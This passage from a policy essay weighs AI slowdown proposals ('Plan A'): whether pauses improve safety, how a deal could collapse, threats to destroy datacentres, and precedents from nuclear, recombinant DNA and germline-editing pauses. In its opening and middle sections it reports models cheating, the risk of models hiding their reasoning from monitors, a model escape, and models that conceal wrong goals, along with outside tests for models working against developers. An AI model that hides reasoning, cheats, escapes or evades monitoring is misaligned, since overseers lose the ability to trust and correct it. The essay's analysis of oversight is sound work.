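Monitoring can also get worse over time. Developers now rely heavily on reading the reasoning a model writes out before it acts, which is useful only as long as that reasoning shows what the model is trying to do. Anthropic discovered in the spring that it had accidentally trained some models on this reasoning, which could teach a model to hide its real thinking. In the study by Chen and colleagues, Claude's attempts to cheat still tended to show up in its reasoning, but Anthropic warns that this might not be true of future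 models.

After investigating the summer's incidents, Anthropic admitted that its pre-release checks had given no warning of misalignment that severe. It also said that monitoring becomes harder to improve as models advance. OpenAI accepts that more powerful systems may be harder to monitor, according to the Chinese news report *OpenAI同日发布两份文件* (吕, 2026). OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in September that no laboratory had made alignment and monitoring reliable enough to keep scaling at full speed for long.

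If monitoring gets harder as capability rises, the kind of delay matters. Developing AI at half the speed would give researchers twice as long to prepare for each new level of capability, but methods that worked on earlier models would keep becoming less effective on new ones. Stopping at one level for several years, as Plan A proposes, would let researchers study models that stay the same, which would give them a much better chance of catching up.

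### A promise that Anthropic dropped

Extra time also does nothing for safety if a company decides it has too much to lose by stopping. Anthropic once committed to pausing the training of powerful models if their capabilities outgrew its safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). It removed that commitment when it rewrote its policy in February 2026. Semafor reported that month that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

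The old promise was weaker than many people thought, because Anthropic had always warned in the policy that it might revise key commitments if other developers didn't keep similar ones. The new version added published safety plans, regular risk reports and steps towards outside review. One argument for the change was that some of the old rules had distorted the company's safety work.

Dropping the promise didn't stop Anthropic from pausing. It froze its training tasks two months later and interrupted more work in the summer. But these pauses lasted weeks and covered only part of its work. The promise was for a case in which Anthropic would lose much more, because it would have to stop while its rivals carried on. Nothing that happened in 2026 shows what Anthropic would do in that case, and whether rivals could agree to stop together is a separate question.

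### Two readings of the pauses

Advocates of delay can reasonably say that the pauses worked. Developers stopped because something had gone wrong, found causes, and restarted with better protection. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the working time its researchers spent on safety and alignment rose by 77% between January and September, and grew faster after the Hugging Face attack. This measures effort, not results, but it contradicts the idea that companies would spend any extra time only on their next product.

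Critics can reply that the companies repaired faults they already knew about. Most of the work went into stronger containment, better monitoring and cleaner training tasks. These would help contain a model that visibly misbehaves, but would help much less against one that knows it has the wrong goals and waits to act on them, which is the failure Kokotajlo most fears. The September escape and the shelved update also suggest that even the visible faults were only partly under control.

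The first reading is right about ordinary faults, and the time spent on Anthropic's April freeze does not seem to have been wasted. The critics are right that nobody has demonstrated progress on the deeper problem, but this doesn't show that a longer delay would fail. Two weeks is enough time to rebuild a test environment but not to develop a new theory of how models acquire goals, and nobody at either company claimed to be trying to do that during a pause.

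The pauses are weak evidence about what ten years would achieve for other reasons too. They were so short that even if extra time helped a lot, the effect would be too small to detect. At the illustrative rate k = 0.1, two weeks would reduce a 50% risk of disaster by only about 0.2 percentage points. Each pause also followed an incident, when the most obvious repairs had not yet been made. Researchers might achieve less in later months because the easy work would be finished, or more because they would have better tools and understand the problem better.

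A total halt can also delay safety research. In September, OpenAI stopped both training its frontier models and using them internally, so its alignment researchers presumably lost access to the systems they most needed to study. After the summer pause, it moved safety and alignment work to the new, more secure environments first. A ten-year slowdown would need to keep safety research going throughout.

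### What would be better evidence

A stronger test would keep capability fixed and measure whether safety improves. Every several months, outside researchers could search models of about the same ability for serious failures, using the same amount of effort each time and tests the developer had never seen. If they found fewer failures each time, extra time would be making AI somewhat safer. They could also train hidden faults into some of the models, as Anthropic did openly with its 80 tasks, and measure how often the developer's own auditors found them. That would be closer to the problem of detecting an AI that conceals its goals.

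Outside evaluators now have some of the access they need. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that OpenAI signed agreements on 16 November with four outside groups, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo will have six people working inside the company for four months. They will examine whether training has given models a reason to work against their developers, whether hard tests can provoke models to do so, whether any model has already tried to inside OpenAI, and whether a model's reasoning would reveal the attempt. Mowshowitz welcomes the arrangement but says it falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September.

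Apollo will publish its conclusions. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, but not findings simply because they are unfavourable. The assessment will show how safe OpenAI's models are at the end of 2026, but Apollo or someone else would have to repeat it a year later, on models that were no more capable, to show whether time is making them safer.

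## Whether a slowdown lasts

If a slowdown collapses, the world goes back to racing, possibly faster than before. The AI Futures Project counts this among the main dangers of its own plan. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, a defence of the plan by one of its co-authors, cites a colleague's estimate that an international slowdown has about a 50% chance of breaking down or seriously degrading within ten years. The estimate comes from *Deal Decline*, a supplement to the plan. If the risk were the same every year, it would be about 7% a year, and a slowdown meant to last 25 years would have less than one chance in five of lasting that long intact.

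The history of arms control treaties partly supports this pessimism. Scott Alexander points out on Astral Codex Ten that the START treaties, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons, held for a few decades but lapsed completely in 2026, and that the nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. But a treaty's effects can outlast it. The world had about 70,000 nuclear warheads in 1986 and has about 12,000 now, and nobody can rebuild the difference quickly. Under Plan A, however, the stock of AI chips would grow enormously while the agreement was in force, so a breakdown would be more dangerous the later it came.

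### A faster race after a breakdown

In Plan A, governments largely pause improvements in AI software around 2030, just before AI would start to speed up its own development. Companies keep adding compute, partly because it helps with safety research. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* objects that if the agreement then fails, the postponed intelligence explosion starts with far more hardware.

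Under the plan, the world's compute grows about fivefold a year from 2030 to 2033, and by roughly 25% to 100% a year from 2034 to 2040. That is about a 100-fold increase by the start of 2033 and about another 100-fold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times as much compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. The first 100-fold increase would therefore make it about 25 times as fast (5 × 5), and the two together about 625 times as fast.

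| Year of breakdown | Compute compared with 2030 | Speed of the explosion | Time taken, if it would have lasted a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2033 | 100 times | 25 times | About two weeks |
| 2040 | 10,000 times | 625 times | About 14 hours |

The figure for 2040 is very uncertain. It varies from about 240 to 1,600 times across the plan's range for compute growth.

A reader of the forum copy of *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* objected that some steps take time however much hardware is available. If researchers have to wait a week for the result of an experiment, more chips won't get it to them sooner. If a tenth of the year-long explosion is spent on such waiting, then under the same estimates it would take about seven weeks in 2033 and about five weeks in 2040. This makes the 14-hour figure hard to believe, but seven weeks would still be far too short for most governments to respond.

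Algorithms would build up along with hardware. Companies would publish new ones, and the group of countries running the agreement would decide which were too dangerous to use. A country that broke the agreement could start using the forbidden ones at once. More countries and companies would also have enough compute to attempt an intelligence explosion. A government that suspected a rival of preparing one would be tempted to go first, so the build-up makes a breakdown more likely as well as more dangerous.

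### The threat to destroy datacentres

Plan A proposes mutually assured compute destruction, a promise to destroy new datacentres if the deal collapses. The United States would build its new datacentres in Mongolia, where it couldn't defend them against China, and China would build its own in Canada. Each country's chips would also need regular permission from the other country to keep running. Each country would keep a reserve of compute about as large as what it had before the deal.

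Forethought doubts that this would work. Inspectors might take days to notice a violation, and by then the cheating country could have copied its best models elsewhere or moved troops in to protect its datacentres. A third power would make this even harder. If Europe caught up and put some of its datacentres within China's reach, the United States would have to rely on China to destroy them.

Forethought worries most that a government could carry out the threat but would choose not to. If China caught the United States cheating and destroyed the American datacentres, it would expect to lose its own. Fear of retaliation deters nuclear powers from attacking first, but here it would discourage China from enforcing the deal. China would also fall further behind the United States, because under the plan it would have more than half as much compute as the United States by 2040 but a reserve only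 a tenth the size of the American one.

The destruction would have to go well beyond datacentres, because a country that kept its chip factories and robots could soon build new ones. By the late 2030s, it would have to include most of the physical economy. Forethought notes that Nvidia successfully lobbied the American government to lift export controls on its chips, and expects far stronger lobbying against destruction on this scale.

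*Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* describes the threat slightly differently, which partly answers the objection. Each country would destroy its own datacentres as it withdrew, to keep the other from capturing them. China could then gain by trying to capture the American datacentres, and the United States would have its own reason to destroy them. That is more believable than a government sacrificing its economy to punish a cheat. But China would still have to move first, knowing that it would probably lose its datacentres in Canada.

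Forethought suggests giving the decision to highly reliable AI systems that would bomb datacentres automatically when they detected a violation. This would remove the hesitation, but a false alarm could then destroy much of the world economy. In Alexander's account of the plan, governments don't trust AI with their most dangerous weapons until about 2040, when most of the period that needs protecting is over. Two of Forethought's smaller proposals look more practical. Countries could keep their armed forces away from their own datacentres, and developers could train AIs everywhere to refuse to look for weaknesses in the inspection system.

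### Pausing the hardware instead

Forethought leans towards a different slowdown, in which governments ban new datacentres and chip factories and let software improve slowly. This would leave much less unused hardware to speed up a later race.

The AI Futures Project prefers hardware growth for two main reasons. With plenty of compute, developers can use less efficient but safer designs, such as models that reason in readable words instead of strings of numbers that people can't follow. Software also leaks, so better algorithms would help secret projects, which couldn't easily get thousands of extra chips.

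Both sides say their approach would be easier to reverse. The AI Futures Project points out that governments can switch off a datacentre but can't make people forget an algorithm. Forethought replies that a world that starts with software can add hardware later, but a world that has already built the hardware will be very reluctant to destroy it. The AI Futures Project is right about what is physically possible, but Forethought is probably right that governments would be reluctant to do it. Forethought isn't sure which approach is safer overall, and it supports the basic idea of Plan A.

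It also warns that the plan would strengthen China. China would gain compute and access to every published algorithm, so if the deal failed and nobody destroyed anything, it would be much better placed to win the race than it is now. This matters a great deal to people who fear a global Chinese dictatorship, but it also helps explain why China might sign.

### Secret projects

An agreement could also stay formally in force while someone cheats. One of the plan's authors estimates that a competent secret Chinese project could divert about 0.5% of the world's compute. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* puts the chance that a covert project overtakes the legal ones, or is on course to, at around 20%. It therefore rates the agreement breaking down as the larger danger.

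Alexander reports an AI Futures Project calculation that a country cheating with even 1.5% of compute would need more than ten years to gain a decisive advantage. A slow project could still win if it found a radically better design. A reader raised this possibility in the comments on Zvi Mowshowitz's introduction to the plan, and a reply cited the model of AI progress in the plan's *Takeoff Supplement* and said that sudden leaps that need little compute seem to be rare. The past record is limited evidence, because AIs as good as top human experts would be looking for new leaps.

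Publishing AI research makes it easier to cheat on a slowdown. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* estimates that secret projects could use about 38% of all AI progress if research were open, but 7% if governments kept algorithms secret. However, open research would also let outsiders see about 90% of the information that helps them judge whether AI is safe, while the strictest secrecy would let them see almost none.

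### What the authors expect from other plans

The AI Futures Project compares Plan A with its alternatives in a supplement, *Comparing Possible Plans*. Hamamoto (2026) reports the supplement's estimates in *What Is AI 2040?*. The outcome figures are Eli Lifland's and assume that someone attempts the plan from early 2029. The last column gives the range of views among five of the plan's authors.

| Plan | What happens | From automated coding to AI that could take over | Chance of avoiding AI takeover | Chance of a great future | Odds that it happens |
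|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | The US and China agree on a verified slowdown | 6 years | 72% | 42% | 3–15% |
| B | The US sabotages Chinese AI and spends the extra time on safety | 2–3 years | 50% | 25% | 8–15% |
| C+ | The US slows its own companies by regulation | 1.5 years | 45% | 25% | 8–25% |
| C | The leading company spends part of its lead on safety | 1.1 years | 40% | 20% | 10–20% |
| D | Companies race at nearly full speed | 1 year | 25% | 10% | 25–50% |

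Lifland is "very much not confident" in the exact numbers but is confident that Plan A is much better than B, C or D. The odds that Plan A happens are slightly lower here than the 5–20% the group gave elsewhere. Kokotajlo discussed on Lawfare's podcast why he changed his own estimate.

Plan A's advantage comes mostly from preventing an AI takeover. Lifland's figures imply that if AI doesn't take over, the chance of a great future is 58% under Plan A and 40% under Plan D. Plan A still leaves a 30% chance that AI doesn't take over but the future isn't great, for example because a few people seize power.

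The AI Futures Project also considers Plan S, an indefinite halt to frontier development. It is sympathetic to Plan S and thinks it might be better than Plan A. Its main objection is that the halt "would plausibly collapse within a decade or so" into another race. Alignment researchers would have only weaker models to study during the halt, so the new race would begin with less safety knowledge. However, a halt would be simpler to run and harder for inexpert regulators to get wrong.

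Whether the danger of a breakdown should put people off Plan A depends on how dangerous they think racing is. Suppose the deal has a 50% chance of holding, and that if it holds, people avoid an AI takeover 95% of the time. If *b* is the chance of avoiding a takeover after a breakdown, the plan's overall chance is 0.475 + 0.5*b*. The plan is then better than racing only if *b* is high enough:

| Chance of avoiding takeover by racing | Chance needed after a breakdown |
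|---|---|
| 10% (Kokotajlo) | None, since the plan is better even if every breakdown ends in a takeover |
| 55% (Ryan Greenblatt, another of the plan's authors) | 15% |
| 90% (an optimist about racing) | 85% |

The 95% is an assumption, but the pattern doesn't depend much on it. For Kokotajlo, a faster race after a collapse can't make the plan a mistake. For the optimist, the plan makes sense only if the race after a collapse would be almost as safe as an ordinary one, which is hard to believe if it would be many times faster. Forethought makes the same point without the arithmetic: dry tinder matters little to someone who is almost certain of extinction, but a great deal to someone who puts the risk at 10%.

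Even if no country cheats, Plan A could also fail in ways that better monitoring wouldn't prevent. The AI Futures Project itself warns that regulators might defer too much to companies, or that a leader might convince himself that it is time to race ahead.

### How earlier pauses ended

Governments and scientists have paused dangerous technologies before. In late 1958, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons while they negotiated a permanent ban. They hadn't agreed how to verify compliance, and weapons designers kept working. At the end of August 1961, the Soviet Union announced that it would resume testing, and it did so within days. That October it set off a 50-megaton bomb, the largest human-made explosion ever. The United States resumed testing too, and in 1962 countries carried out 178 tests, more than in any other year.

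This pause had little effect on which weapons countries built, since they already had hydrogen bombs and soon had better ones. But the negotiations survived the burst of testing, and in 1963 the three countries signed a treaty that moved their tests underground, which greatly reduced radioactive fallout.

The burst of tests is a good precedent for Forethought's worry, because both sides kept the means to resume and used them as soon as the pause ended. A similar burst of AI development would be more dangerous for two reasons. First, seismometers and air samples could reveal many nuclear tests from abroad, but a training run looks much like other datacentre work unless inspectors can see inside. Second, AI, unlike a bomb, can help design its successor. The world had time after 1961 to calm down and negotiate again, but it might not after an intelligence explosion.

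In the interview introduced by Rodriguez and Cox, Kokotajlo adds that AI differs from nuclear weapons in a way that favours an agreement. Superintelligence might turn on the country that has it, which nuclear weapons are very unlikely to do. It might also help a president become a dictator at home, which is hard to do with nuclear weapons. A country in the lead therefore has reasons of its own to want limits.

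Biologists had more success in the 1970s. In July 1974, Paul Berg and other leading researchers asked their colleagues to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. They feared that someone might accidentally create a dangerous microbe. About 140 people met at Asilomar in California the following February and replaced the pause with safety rules that required more secure laboratories for riskier experiments. Researchers also developed weakened bacteria that were unlikely to survive outside a laboratory. The US National Institutes of Health issued guidelines in 1976 and relaxed them as the work proved safer than people had feared, but the guidelines still exist.

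The pause barely delayed the technology. Scientists made human insulin in bacteria by 1978, and patients could buy it from 1982. But the pause changed how researchers worked, because they used those months to devise and agree on precautions. Of the three cases, this is the best evidence that a short delay can lead to lasting improvements.

The biologists' pause would be harder to repeat with AI. The biologists were a small group who depended on public money, and almost nobody was yet making money from the technique. They could also test their fears one experiment at a time, whereas a superintelligence might hide its faults. Even so, openness among Western scientists did not stop the Soviet Union from secretly using genetic engineering in a biological weapons programme during the same period.

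The restraint on editing the human germline (making genetic changes that a child will pass on) has lasted longest in practice. In December 2015, an international summit said it would be irresponsible to create edited babies until the method was safe and society broadly agreed. The Chinese scientist He Jiankui did so anyway, announcing the birth of edited twins in 2018. A third edited child was born later. A Chinese court sentenced He to three years in prison.

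There is no binding worldwide ban, but dozens of countries forbid the practice. Researchers have used the same editing tools for other purposes, including a treatment for sickle cell disease that regulators approved in 2023. That treatment doesn't affect patients' children. So the restraint has changed what people built, at least so far. By late 2025, however, several American start-ups were planning research towards edited embryos.

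One reason for this success is that few people had much to gain by defecting. Parents at risk of passing on a disease can often screen embryos instead of editing them, and a country that edited its babies would wait decades for any advantage. AI could give a company or an army an advantage within months. A single defector would also matter much more, since He Jiankui's experiment affected three children and a misaligned superintelligence could affect everyone.

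Plan A's open-research rule would make cheating less tempting for companies, but *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* says that many researchers would pursue better AI anyway because they enjoy the work. Governments would still have military reasons to cheat.

### Where governments stand

American and Chinese leaders are talking about AI risk, but nothing they have announced would slow development. Fear of a catastrophe had put AI at the top of their agenda before they met in Washington in September 2026, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026). They agreed to hold a regular dialogue and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. Berkowitz reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) that the next meeting was due by November.

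The White House called its dialogue with China the Super Intelligence Dialogue, which is misleading because Trump uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. The Chinese statement, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), calls it the China-U.S. AI Dialogue. Both governments describe its purpose as exchanging views on risks and benefits.

On 10 November, US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said he also expected the US and China to share good practice in testing advanced models before release and keeping people in charge of them. He planned to travel to Shenzhen the following week for Trump's third meeting of the year with Xi Jinping, and a fourth was expected in December. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) adds that Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to impose new guardrails because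 he wanted to preserve American leadership.

At home, Trump has preferred voluntary promises. On 29 September he signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The Associated Press described it as an agreement by the companies to police themselves, with internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The accord has no legal force. Good auditors might catch dangerous practices, but these measures wouldn't stop companies from racing.

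Incident reports and shared testing methods are useful, and officials who talk regularly may find it easier to negotiate a larger agreement. Kokotajlo compares the cooperation he wants to that between American and Soviet staff in the Second World War, who coordinated constantly without trusting each other. But those governments already had a common enemy. A columnist at Semafor thought Plan A read like a fairy tale in which world leaders set aside politics and greed.

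Inspection is the largest gap between the present talks and a slowdown, and the announcements of 2026 don't address it. In the first year of Plan A, companies declare their large purchases of chips, and each country sends inspectors to the other's datacentres. In the scenario's Plan C branch, talks fail because China insists on inspections and the United States won't allow them.

Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to do the same. Chinese developers learn a lot from American models, so he expects slower American progress to slow China as well. On 30 September he told a Senate subcommittee that the leading laboratories use about half their compute for AI research and development, and that cutting this to around 10% would slow the race considerably. An American law wouldn't need China's consent, but a future government could repeal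 it, especially if China caught up.

Anyone who wants the option of a verified deal has to prepare before governments agree to one. Kokotajlo estimates that the first monitoring equipment would cost less than $10 billion, and Alexander says preparation would take one or two years. For the scenario's 2029 agreement, engineers would need to start by about 2027 or 2028.
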